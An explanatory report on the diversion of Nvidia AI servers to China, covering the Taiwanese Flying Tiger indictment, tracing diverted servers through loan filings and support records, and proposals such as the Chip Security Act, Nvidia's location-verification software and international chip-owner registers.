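Even the false figure was too low for 130 B300 servers. It was exactly 10 kilowatts per server, so whoever chose it may have used the rule of thumb for older machines. An engineer who knew the B300 could have questioned the order from the altered document alone. Flying Tiger might have replied that it would install the servers in stages or that they would rarely all run at full power, but no such explanation could have accounted for the gap between 100 kilowatts and 1.8 megawatts.

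The original quotation may have been an honest offer for a small installation. The two servers in the first transaction would have needed only 28 kilowatts. If Supermicro had approved those two first and held back the rest until Flying Tiger had a site for them, it would have had a second chance to find the problem.

Flying Tiger had also rented too little space for 130 servers. Even at four servers to a rack, it would have needed 33 racks with 56 kilowatts of power each. Many ordinary data centers supply 10 kilowatts or less to a rented rack, which isn't enough for even one B300 server at full power. Prosecutors say the space also lacked the network bandwidth for that many servers.

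### The inspection on September 10

Chang, Lin, Lu and Flying Tiger's general manager attended the inspection, along with Nvidia and Supermicro staff who allegedly knew nothing of the plan. Flying Tiger presented Chief Telecom's quotation as its lease. A quotation shows what a data center would charge but doesn't prove that the customer has rented anything. If an inspector had insisted on a signed contract, the sale might have ended that day.

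The inspectors needed to read the ratings on the electrical equipment serving Flying Tiger's racks and compare them with the contract. Supermicro hadn't delivered the servers yet, so there were none to count, and a modern machine room looks much the same whether it can supply 100 kilowatts or two megawatts.

The inspectors could also have phoned Chief Telecom, but the obvious person to ask was its project manager, Tsai, another defendant, who allegedly helped make it look as though Flying Tiger had rented enough space. A data center's confirmation is reliable only if the employee who gives it is honest. The inspectors would have had a better chance of learning the truth from Chief Telecom's finance department, which should know how much rent Flying Tiger paid, or from the engineers responsible for the building's power.

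After prosecutors searched its offices in June 2026, Chief Telecom replied that it only provides data center space and has no authority over customers' equipment, according to DIGITIMES's *是方捲入AI伺服器走私案疑雲 澄清與客戶行為無涉、營運一切正常* (2026). That fairly answers where the servers went, since a landlord can't usually stop a tenant from removing its own machines. The reply doesn't account for the quotation, because Chief Telecom certainly knew how much power it had offered.

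The group allegedly used the site again in March 2026, keeping the 64 servers from the second transaction there for a time and passing it off as their final location. These servers were real, unlike the dummies in the Company-1 case. According to SETN's headline, the connected cables and working indicator lights fooled even experts.

A light shows that a server has power, but not that anyone is using it. If the site still had only 100 kilowatts, the 64 servers could have averaged no more than 1.6 kilowatts each, far too little for serious AI work. An inspector could have asked Flying Tiger to run all of them at full load for ten minutes, which 100 kilowatts couldn't have supported.

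### The accused insiders

Prosecutors allege that people inside the companies helped with nearly every step. Lin, a senior sales manager at Supermicro, told Flying Tiger how Supermicro reviewed orders so it could prepare the right papers in advance. He also put Flying Tiger in touch with Chang, who could request its quota. After the inspection, Chang emailed his superiors at Nvidia to say the checks were complete and ask them to approve the order.

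The people approving the sale relied on Chang's email, and they probably had no practical way to know that the site was too small unless someone at the inspection told them. If Nvidia had required the email to include photographs of the electrical equipment and a copy of the lease, a colleague in another country could have checked both in an hour.

According to 王, a second Supermicro sales manager realised during the second deliveries that the servers were going to China. He allegedly hinted at this to Lin, who agreed to give him a share of the money. Prosecutors also suspect that Supermicro staff earned performance bonuses from the sales. A company that pays sales staff for each server they sell can't rely on them as its main defence against bad customers.

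The table sets the checks against the allegations. Its right-hand column suggests evidence that didn't depend on the accused employees.

| Check | How the group allegedly got past it | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Flying Tiger joined before it had found its Chinese customers | A new review of the company when it ordered 130 servers |
| Source of funds | Albatron paid first | Bank records of Flying Tiger's payments to Albatron |
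| End-user statement | Flying Tiger declared its own use in Taiwan | A business plan, and interviews with the engineers who would run the servers |
| Site inspection | A quotation passed for a lease, and Chang reported success | Signed contract and electrical ratings, checked by an outside engineer |
| Ban on resale | Flying Tiger resold the servers after delivery | Export declarations and unannounced visits |

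The allegations involve people whose jobs gave them a reason to want the sale. Choosing the inspector at random from another office would have cost little and made the group's task much harder, because the group wouldn't have known in advance whom to win over. An outside engineer could still be bribed, and Nvidia can't treat every account manager as a suspect.

### Forgery and breach of trust

Exporting advanced chips to China is not a crime in Taiwan, according to Domino Theory. US export rules can still apply to American technology sent from Taiwan, but Keelung prosecutors enforce Taiwanese law. They charged eight people with forgery and breach of trust, and the ninth only over the money taken from Albatron.

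The forgery charge covers the false papers. Breach of trust applies to someone who manages another person's affairs and betrays that duty. It fits the Nvidia and Supermicro managers well, because their employers relied on them to protect the companies' interests. Flying Tiger's general manager worked for neither company, so the charge fits him less well, and prosecutors presumably treat him as an accomplice.

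As in Singapore, the prosecutors have a case because the buyer gave the sellers false answers. Without the end-user statement and the inspection, the prosecutors would have had fewer false documents on which to base charges.

The penalties are modest, however. Prosecutors want the statutory maximum of five years for Chang, Lin and two others, three years for Tsai and Flying Tiger's general manager, and 18 months for another defendant. They also want six years for Lin over Albatron's money. They have asked the court to be lenient with Lu and the ninth defendant, who confessed and cooperated.

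Taiwan could make unlicensed chip exports to China a crime, so that prosecutors would no longer need to prove that somebody owed Nvidia a duty. Exporters could reasonably worry about going to prison if the list of restricted chips changed as often as the American one has. Limiting the law to people who knowingly lie about the destination would address much of that worry.

### How customs stopped the last batch

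The final 56 servers were also due to leave through Japan. Customs officers noticed irregularities and demanded the export permit that Taiwan requires for strategic high-tech goods. Officials then seized the servers before they could leave. The reports don't say what the officers noticed, but prosecutors allege that the group prepared false website material and export applications, so the officers may have found problems in the paperwork.

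Customs missed eight servers from the same transaction, which had already left for Japan. But officers could ask for a permit because of what the goods were, even though the declared destination was a friendly country. They didn't need to know what Flying Tiger had promised Supermicro.

Supermicro had a statement that the servers would stay in Taiwan, and customs had papers for sending them abroad, but neither had both. If customs officers had been able to look up the declared installation site, they could have discovered the scheme at the first export. This would require Supermicro to share customer data with the government, and some customers would object, but a search limited to the serial numbers on an export form would reveal little about other customers.

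The investigation may have started with a drug case. SETN's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* reports that it did and credits Taiwan's coast guard. A coast guard photograph in Taipei Times' *Tech execs held in China chip smuggling case* shows Supermicro servers in a Keelung warehouse on May 20, 2026. The next day, prosecutors said they were seeking to detain three suspects in Taiwan's first crackdown on chip smuggling, according to Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026). It isn't clear how the drug case led to the servers, or whether customs officers raised their doubts before or after it did.

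Supermicro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees. That could be true even if the case began with drugs, since the company's files would show who had handled Flying Tiger's order. No published account suggests that Supermicro's ordinary checks found the diversion first.

### Nvidia's response

Prosecutors haven't accused Nvidia itself of wrongdoing. After the indictment, a spokesperson said the company would work with the Taiwanese authorities "to help them resolve the allegations as quickly as possible." In November, SETN's *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員* relayed foreign press reports that Nvidia had privately asked Taiwanese officials for help. The prosecutors' office said it knew nothing about any such request.

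By late August, after the tighter checks Chen reported, Nvidia had removed more than half of its Asian customers from the approved list, according to TNW. With fewer customers, Nvidia can examine each one more closely. But Flying Tiger allegedly passed because an Nvidia manager vouched for it, and that could still happen with a shorter list. Honest small companies may also be removed because they bring in too little money to justify a review.

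Nvidia doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it still lets an account manager certify an inspection of his own customer's site. As of early December 2026, no verdict in the Keelung case appears to be public.

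## Tracing a server after delivery through shipping and support records

Taiwanese customs officers stopped 56 of Flying Tiger's servers at the border, where they could still ask for a permit. After a server crosses the border, an investigator may know only its serial number, not who bought it. On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a rack with 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, built by the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, was in a Shanghai data center. Three days later, Gigabyte said it had shipped the machine with that rack's serial number to a customer in Malaysia.

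### From a loan filing to a Malaysian customer

The company Shanghai Shuoyao had offered the rack, a GB300 NVL72, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). According to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), the documents that reached Chinese regulators in November included the rack's serial number. Stan (2026) writes in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* that Bloomberg's reporters entered the number into a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte as the builder.

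Manufacturers publish warranty lookups so that owners and second-hand buyers can check whether a machine is still covered. The lookups don't normally show the customer's name, so the reporters needed Gigabyte to finish the trace. Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought the rack, citing company policy. It then matched the number to its shipments from late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), but still didn't name the customer.

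| Step | Record | Who can read it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the machine | Loan filing | The lender, Chinese regulators and, in this case, reporters | Serial number and a Shanghai data center |
| Identify the manufacturer | Warranty database | Anyone with the serial number | Gigabyte |
| Identify the sale | Shipping records | Gigabyte | A Malaysian customer, late 2025 |
| Follow the rack out of Malaysia | The customer's own sales and shipping papers, and any customs filing | The customer and Malaysian officials | Nothing public |

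Gigabyte said that the rack should not have ended up in Shanghai and that it didn't know how the rack got there. However, Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) reports that the company was still investigating whether the Shanghai rack was the one it had shipped.

That caution is reasonable, because a borrower can exaggerate its collateral. The loan comes to about $194,000 for each of the 72 GPUs, which is more than they seem to be worth based on the reported Chinese price of B300 servers, so the lender probably relied on other security or income as well. But a borrower is unlikely to invent a number that happens to belong to a real GB300 rack, so somebody at Shuoyao had probably seen the machine or its papers.

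Gigabyte called the rack a sample machine and said it had obtained an export permit before shipping it. DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026) describes this as an American permit, while the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) mentions only an export permit. An investigator looking for the customer's name and declared use would need to know which government issued it. BIS should have those details on file if it issued a licence, but officials in Taipei would have them if Gigabyte had only the permit that Taiwan requires for strategic goods.

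This sample held as many GPUs as nine eight-GPU servers. Samples can look like minor shipments because customers use them to test a system before ordering more. The published accounts don't mention anyone visiting the Malaysian site before or after delivery.

Newtalk reports that Gigabyte was comparing its internal systems with customs documents and had asked the customer for proof of where the equipment went. If the customer still had the rack, it could prove this in an afternoon by switching the rack on during a video call and reading the serial numbers from the electronics rather than from labels, which can be moved. The rack weighs more than 1,500 kilograms, so nobody could bring it back from Shanghai overnight for the call.

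Gigabyte promised to stop shipments immediately if it found that the customer had broken their agreement. It believed it had already sent the customer more small shipments after the rack. A more careful seller would pause new deliveries first and resume them once it had seen the machine. If another server went missing after the Bloomberg report, Gigabyte would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect this customer.

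The company already required written assurances against diversion and told customers not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities. Serial numbers can help check whether customers kept such promises, but often only after the fact, as TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) points out. In this case, they helped about a year after the sale, and only because the borrower needed a loan.

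### Nearly 400 more servers

New York Times reporters used the same method on a larger scale. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that they reviewed hundreds of pages of loan filings submitted to China's central bank. The filings listed serial numbers of "AI high-performance servers" without naming Nvidia. The reporters compared the numbers with records on Supermicro's and Gigabyte's websites and identified nearly 400 servers at three companies with ties to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Most of the servers contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained Blackwell chips.

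Supermicro replied that it did not do business with those companies. As with Megaspeed, its files could still show who first bought the servers. If two or three customers bought most of them, Supermicro would have only a few customers to question. If the machines came from 40 customers, they more likely passed through a second-hand trader or several resellers. Publishing the customers' names could harm a company that had lawfully sold its old servers, but Supermicro could give the names to BIS privately. Gigabyte asked the newspaper for the records and said it was looking into the matter.

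A serial number also helps date a sale, and whether anyone broke a rule can depend on that date. The United States began to allow H200 sales to China in December 2025, so an H200 in Shanghai today doesn't prove diversion. Many of the filings predate that decision.

In April 2024, Reuters found Chinese tenders for Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte servers with restricted Nvidia chips, but it didn't have the serial numbers. The sellers were 11 little-known Chinese retailers, according to the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP, and Reuters couldn't determine whether they had used stock from before the United States tightened its rules in November 2023. With the serial numbers, the three manufacturers could have looked up when each machine left the factory. A date after the rule change would have ruled out old stock. An earlier date would have been less useful, since a server can sit legally in a warehouse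 for months before somebody diverts it.

### Dell servers sent from India to Russia

In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, had sent 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August of that year, with a declared value of about $300 million. Its reporters used customs data and did not start from a serial number.

These figures work out to $270,000 per server, almost exactly what English's manufacturer charged for an eight-GPU machine in late 2023. At eight GPUs each, the servers would hold 8,888 GPUs and need about 11 megawatts of power. A drug company might use a few such servers to search for new medicines, but it would not normally export more than a thousand.

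Dell responded that its distributors and resellers must follow export rules and that it can end its relationship with any that don't. The response doesn't identify who bought the servers from Dell. Shreya may never have appeared in Dell's records if it got the servers through a distributor or another Indian company.

The United States sanctioned Shreya on October 30, 2024, days after the report, as part of a large set of measures against Russia's suppliers. India's foreign ministry said it understood that the sanctioned Indian companies had not broken Indian law. The sanctions make it risky for banks and suppliers to deal with Shreya, but they don't recover the servers or reveal who supplied them.

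A customs record can list the exporter and recipient for a border crossing that doesn't appear in Dell's files. If it gives only a model name and a quantity, Dell can't match it to particular sales. Dell would have to list every XE9680 sold to buyers in or near India, then ask each buyer to show that it still had its machines. If Indian exporters had to enter serial numbers, Dell could identify the original buyers in a day.

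Customs figures can also disagree with a supplier's. According to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026), customs data showed that Megaspeed imported more than 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and late 2025, while Nvidia's own records listed about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't necessarily mean that GPUs went to China, because customs data could count a server's GPUs twice if Megaspeed moved it between subsidiaries in different countries. Nvidia says its checks found no sign of diversion. A list of serial numbers would show how much of the gap is double counting.

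### What a support request reveals

A seller can also learn that a server has moved when the owner asks for help. The support desk needs the serial number to check that the server is covered and an address to send a part. A clerk or a simple program could notice if that address is in a country where the manufacturer sold no such machine.

| Event | What the manufacturer can learn about location | Why it may learn nothing |
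|---|---|---|
| Installation or on-site repair | The room where a technician saw the machine that day | The owner's staff do the work |
| Spare part by courier | A delivery address, perhaps an office or warehouse | The owner has spares |
| Transfer of ownership | The address that the new owner declares | Nobody submits the form |
| Request to move on-site cover | The new site | The owner doesn't need on-site cover there |
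| Firmware download | The account and internet address of the person downloading | The owner doesn't update, or gets the file elsewhere |
| Software licence | The licensee's name and possibly an internet address | The software is free or checks its licence locally |
| Remote monitoring | Regular messages and a site address that the customer entered | Monitoring is off, or the machine is offline |

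Only the first of these puts a person next to the server. In the others, the manufacturer has to rely on an address or an internet connection, and either may belong to an office in another city.

Dell's service terms tie on-site support to the location on the customer's invoice, and support after a move depends on what Dell offers in the new place. An owner who wants a technician within four hours therefore has good reason to report a move. But a laboratory that buys a used server with an expired warranty gains little by filling in Dell's ownership-transfer form.

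HPE has a little more leverage because it restricts many of its server firmware packages to customers whose accounts are linked to a valid warranty or support contract. But servers can run for a long time on old firmware, and one authorised customer can download a file and copy it to many machines.

Nvidia's drivers are free, so a server can do AI work without its owner buying any software. Nvidia charges for some business software, such as the software licensed in East Texas A&M's order. Customers can run the licence server for this software inside their own network with no internet connection, as many banks and defence contractors need to do, so the machines using it won't necessarily contact Nvidia.

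### Remote monitoring

Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro offer software that can report a fault without a call from the customer. Dell's Secure Connect Gateway collects health data from a customer's machines and can open a support case automatically. HPE builds a similar connection into iLO, the small management computer inside its servers. Lenovo calls its version Call Home, and Supermicro's Server Manager can send a service call by email.

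These systems give a manufacturer much better evidence of a server's location than an old invoice. A server that reports every week from a university's network is probably still at the university. If the reports started coming from another country, the manufacturer could ask about the move while the machine was still easy to find.

The customer has to switch the monitoring on and can switch it off. Many customers put one gateway in front of all their servers, so the manufacturer sees the gateway's internet address and relies on the location the customer entered for each server. Laboratories with sensitive data often keep their servers offline. A manufacturer therefore can't treat a missing connection as a sign that a server has been diverted, because its most careful customers' servers may also be disconnected.

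Manufacturers monitor servers to speed up repairs. If they started using the monitoring to enforce export rules, some honest customers would turn it off, and the manufacturers would lose both the fault reports and the locations of those servers. Location checks designed to enforce export rules are a separate proposal, and Nvidia said on November 30 that it would start requiring them of overseas buyers.

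### When nobody calls

How much a manufacturer can infer from a lack of support requests depends on how often servers break. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted a training run on 16,384 H100s about 220 times in 54 days. That is roughly 9% per GPU per year, or 0.73 faults a year for an eight-GPU server.

If faults occur independently at that rate, the chance that *n* servers go a full year without one is about *e*^(−0.73*n*). For one server it is 48%, so it would be ordinary for a laboratory with a single server not to phone Dell in the first year. For five servers it is under 3%. The 1,111 machines in Russia would have had around 800 faults a year.

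A restart fixes many of these faults, and a large operator may keep its own spares and technicians. The figures also come from one very demanding job. Even so, a customer with hundreds of servers under warranty who never asks for a part is unusual, and a manufacturer could find such customers with one search of its support database. An easy next step would be to call and ask how the machines are running. The search wouldn't work for a small fleet, and it is less useful if the customer bought through a reseller that handles repairs itself.

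### Repair outside official channels

Nvidia argues that diverted systems are a bad investment because it supports only authorised products, and that nobody can run a data center properly without approved hardware, software and technical help. This argument has some force because large systems fail often, as Meta's figures suggest, and a GB300 rack with liquid cooling and 72 linked GPUs is much harder to repair than a workstation.

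Reuters reported in July 2025 that Chinese buyers could also get help from about a dozen small companies, mostly in Shenzhen, that repaired Nvidia chips the United States doesn't allow into China. One of them handled up to 500 AI chips a month and had a room for 256 servers where it could test repairs under realistic conditions. Another charged around a tenth of a chip's original price for a repair.

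At that rate, repairing every GPU in a server once would add less than 10% to the server's original cost. B300 servers reportedly sell in China for close to double the American price, so buyers who pay that premium are unlikely to be deterred by the repair bill. Downtime may cost them more than the repairs, especially if a shop has no new parts and has to take them from broken machines.

The loss of support therefore probably raises the price of a diverted server more than it discourages buyers. It may deter some buyers of the newest racks, which few outsiders have the tools or experience to service, but the Shanghai filings suggest that it didn't deter all of them.

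Refusing support also eliminates a record of where the server is. An owner who expects Nvidia or Dell to refuse has no reason to submit a serial number and a Chinese address. A repair shop in China may write both down, but the repair is legal there and BIS can't demand the shop's files. The manufacturer's database still lists the first buyer and shows no support calls.

US law forbids manufacturers to service an item that they know somebody exported illegally, but they could still record every request before refusing it, including the serial number, the caller's contact details and the address where the part would be sent. Smugglers would soon learn not to call, but some second-hand owners would still call because they don't know how their server entered the country. One such call could lead the manufacturer back to a customer who is still placing orders.

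## Proposals to register buyers and report diversion

Gigabyte learned from reporters that one of its racks might be in Shanghai. Other sellers may learn of a diverted machine through an unusual support call, but US export rules generally don't require them to report it. Lawmakers and Nvidia want exporters or their customers to check where chips are after delivery. Researchers studying possible AI treaties have gone further and proposed central registers of who owns the chips.

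### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. By July, senators planned to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress still has to pass the defence bill.

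Huizenga (2026) offered the most detailed version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, for the House defence bill in June, and the final text may differ. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism could be outside the chip, such as a regular audit or inventory at the end user's approved site. Alternatively, a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the machines, including their repair and disposal, could regularly state that every product is accounted for. The mechanism could also be a "ping", a signal that a chip exchanges with a trusted server to show roughly where it is.

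The proposed duty to report diversion has weakened. A 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website would have made anyone with an export licence or similar authorisation promptly report credible information that a product was in the wrong place. Under the June 2026 text, the Commerce Department "may" include a reporting duty in its final rule. If it did, firms would tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a product hadn't been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. They would also report signs of tampering.

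These versions could apply differently to a manufacturer that gets a call from Shanghai about a server it sold to Malaysia. The 2025 draft would have required a report if the manufacturer held an export licence for that server. Under the newer text, the duty to report depends on a failed location check, so the call alone might not trigger it. BIS could close this gap by listing support requests, customers' tips and press reports as reasons to run a check.

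The June text would also let the Commerce Department record each covered product's location and current end user, which would be close to a federal register of foreign buyers. The department could require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or exporting the product to supply the information. A reseller that now keeps the end user's name in its own files might have to hand it over even if no investigation was under way.

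Huizenga's text doesn't apply to chips in the United States or to products not designed or marketed for AI data centers. It also doesn't tell the department to require kill switches, geofencing or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The department could waive the requirements if they burdened US competitiveness too much and met certain other conditions, but it would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative justification 30 days in advance.

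The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in showing that his bill would work, but Nvidia's later announcement about its own software supports his account. Audits aren't new, but dummy servers allegedly passed them in Southeast Asia, and it is unclear whether BIS would insist on better ones.

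### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional service to help data center operators monitor their GPUs. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, is free. A small program on each server sends Nvidia information about temperature, power use, faults and configuration. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the service already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs.

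On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the service so it could verify the location and identity of their products. Nvidia hasn't given a start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In Southeast Asia, cloud providers reportedly must join the monitoring programme to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

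The software can estimate a GPU's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, as The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* explains. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the GPU can be at most this far away:

distance ≤ 100 × *t* kilometres

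Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a GPU in 3 milliseconds. The GPU must be within 300 kilometres, so it can't be in Shanghai, where a reply would take at least 37 milliseconds. An owner can delay the reply to make the GPU look farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make it look closer.

Cables take indirect routes, and network equipment adds delays. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but it may not be enough to distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait.

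A quick reply also proves little unless the GPU signs it with its secret key, because another computer could have sent it. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence supports this kind of attestation on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Most of the nearly 400 servers in the Chinese loan filings had Hopper chips. The service supports only data center GPUs from these three generations, so it doesn't cover the older A100 or, probably, the Ohio robotics company's workstation.

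Making the service compulsory would give Nvidia more information when a GPU stops reporting. If a neocloud had to enrol all its GPUs and 64 stopped reporting on the same day, Nvidia could ask why and send someone to check. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites.

Nvidia's requirement depends on the type of customer, and Nvidia hasn't published a minimum number of GPUs. A Malaysian neocloud with 50 GPUs might have to install the software, while a Malaysian university with 500 might not. The neocloud would report to Nvidia, which may or may not pass the information on to BIS.

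### Registers of chip owners

Location checks work only on machines that somebody has enrolled. A register would start from a list of all the relevant chips and record who owns each one. In a 2023 paper on verifying rules for large training runs, Yonadav Shavit explained why a treaty might need such a list. Shavit proposed that inspectors check evidence of what AI chips had trained. A developer could evade these checks by secretly collecting a large stock of other chips, so Shavit also called for monitoring the supply chain.

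*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which cites Shavit's work, proposes that chip owners and data center operators register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator. Each sale would require an update with the new owner and location. The paper also proposes a register of data centers, including those without AI chips that operators could convert later. It suggests a threshold of one megawatt, which it equates to about 1,000 H100s.

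Other proposals put the duty on sellers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which each state-of-the-art chip would have a unique ID, and producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Later stages would add random audits and location checks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have chipmakers, factories and suppliers report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body. That body would first have to define what counts as a high-performance AI chip.

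*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. It would give each government 120 days to find clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, register them with an international technical body and move them into declared facilities. Governments would also have to give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, including transfers within one country.

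A government with 120 days to find every such cluster would probably begin with sellers' files. It could ask Dell, Supermicro and their distributors for records of all their AI server sales, then ask the buyers where the machines were. It would struggle to trace domestic sales from four years earlier, because US export rules don't require sellers to keep records of them.

| Proposal | Who would report | What they would report | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
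|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Exporters and other firms, if the final rule requires it | Failed checks, tampering, and end users on request | Covered data center products sent abroad | Awaiting a vote in the defence bill |
| Nvidia's software requirement | Neoclouds outside the United States | Location and identity of GPUs, to Nvidia | No minimum published | Announced without a start date |
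| Register of owners | Chip owners and data center operators | Chips, locations and each sale | AI chips; data centers over one megawatt | Research proposal |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Producers, sellers and resellers | Every transfer | State-of-the-art AI chips | Research proposal |
| Global compute supply registry | Chipmakers, factories and suppliers | Production, specifications and sales | Not yet defined | Research proposal |
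| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | Governments | Clusters, and transfers in advance | More than 16 H100s per cluster | Draft that no government has adopted |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates chip registers as feasible in the near term. One reason is that fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced chips in 2023, so inspectors could count the chips at the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also rates a register of owners as highly feasible and estimates that it would take less than a year.

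These ratings are more convincing for counting new chips than for tracking them through resales. A few factories can report their output every month, but thousands of resellers, universities and small companies would have to report what happened to the chips afterward, and some would forget to do so. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify AI agreements, assesses only technical feasibility, not the legal and commercial difficulties that may well determine whether a small reseller reports its sales.

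### Twenty orders from five sellers

Suppose a buyer wants 160 H200s and places 20 orders, each for one eight-GPU server, spread evenly across five sellers. Each seller supplies four servers, for a total of 32 GPUs. No seller knows about the other four sellers, but a shared register would list all 160 GPUs.

The threshold determines whether pooling the records matters. An H200 has about the same processing performance as an H100, so they count equally in the table. The table also includes the site-inspection threshold from the Taiwanese case.

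| Threshold | One order: 8 GPUs | One seller: 32 GPUs | All five sellers: 160 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: more than 16 H100s | Below | Above | Above |
| Taiwan site inspection: about 64 GPUs | Below | Below | Above |
| Data center register: about 1,000 H100s | Below | Below | Below |

Under the draft treaty's threshold, each seller could notice the buyer by adding up the four orders it received. With a threshold of 64 GPUs, a shared register would be needed, because only the sellers' combined total is high enough to prompt an inspection. With a threshold of one megawatt, even perfect pooling of records wouldn't help, because the 20 servers need about 200 kilowatts and five times as many would only just reach the limit.

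The total also doesn't show whether the buyer has built a cluster, which is what the draft treaty applies to. The servers could be in 20 unconnected laboratories, so an official would still have to ask where they were and how their owner had connected them.

This example assumes that all 20 orders are in the same name. If the buyer used a different company for each seller, a register that matched only names would list five customers with 32 GPUs each. Officials could recover the total by comparing other details:

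| Seller | Buyer | Delivery address | Registered owner | Paying account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company A | Warehouse X | Owner P | Account 1 |
| 2 | Company B | Warehouse X | Nominee | Account 2 |
| 3 | Company C | Warehouse X | Nominee | Account 3 |
| 4 | Company D | Office Y | Owner P | Account 4 |
| 5 | Company E | Office Z | Nominee | Account 2 |

The shared warehouse links Companies A, B and C, whose combined 96 GPUs are already enough to prompt a site inspection under the Taiwanese scheme. Owner P links Company D to Company A, which brings the total to 128. Company E has its own address and hides its owner, but it pays from the same account as Company B, so officials can add its servers, bringing the total to 160.

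To make all these links, the register would have to record the owner behind the buying company and the account used to pay, as well as the owner and location of each chip. In an indirect sale, the reseller would have to supply the payment details.

A careful buyer could use 20 companies with separate addresses, owners and bank accounts, but that would cost more and involve more people who might reveal the scheme. To train a large model, the buyer would also have to bring the servers together or link them over a network. If the register required owners to report moves, a buyer who brought the servers together would have to lie again to hide it, and an inspector could catch the lie by visiting any of the 20 addresses.

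Matching details can also link innocent companies. Many businesses rent space in the same data center, and thousands can share the address of one registration agent. A lender may pay for servers that belong to dozens of unrelated customers. Officials should therefore treat a match only as a reason to ask questions.

### Objections from sellers and owners

Resellers already worry that manufacturers will approach their customers directly, and a leaked register would give rivals a list of sales leads. Neoclouds face a similar problem because Nvidia now wants to know who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates GPUs (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*).

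A regulator could reduce this risk by holding the register itself and never showing one seller's entries to another. Sellers could also send coded company numbers and addresses, which officials would decode only when a total passed the threshold. The coding would need a secret key, because otherwise anyone with a list of addresses could encode them all and compare the results. It would also need standard spellings, since "Street" and "St" would produce different codes. Because careful design can reduce the risk to confidentiality, that risk is a weak argument against having a register.

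A register would burden small sellers most. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the Illinois server seller International Computer Concepts, told Martin that BIS's November 2026 rules added a new layer of compliance for honest Malaysian customers who had already passed screening. A register would add more paperwork. Rudometkin also said his company would readily adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

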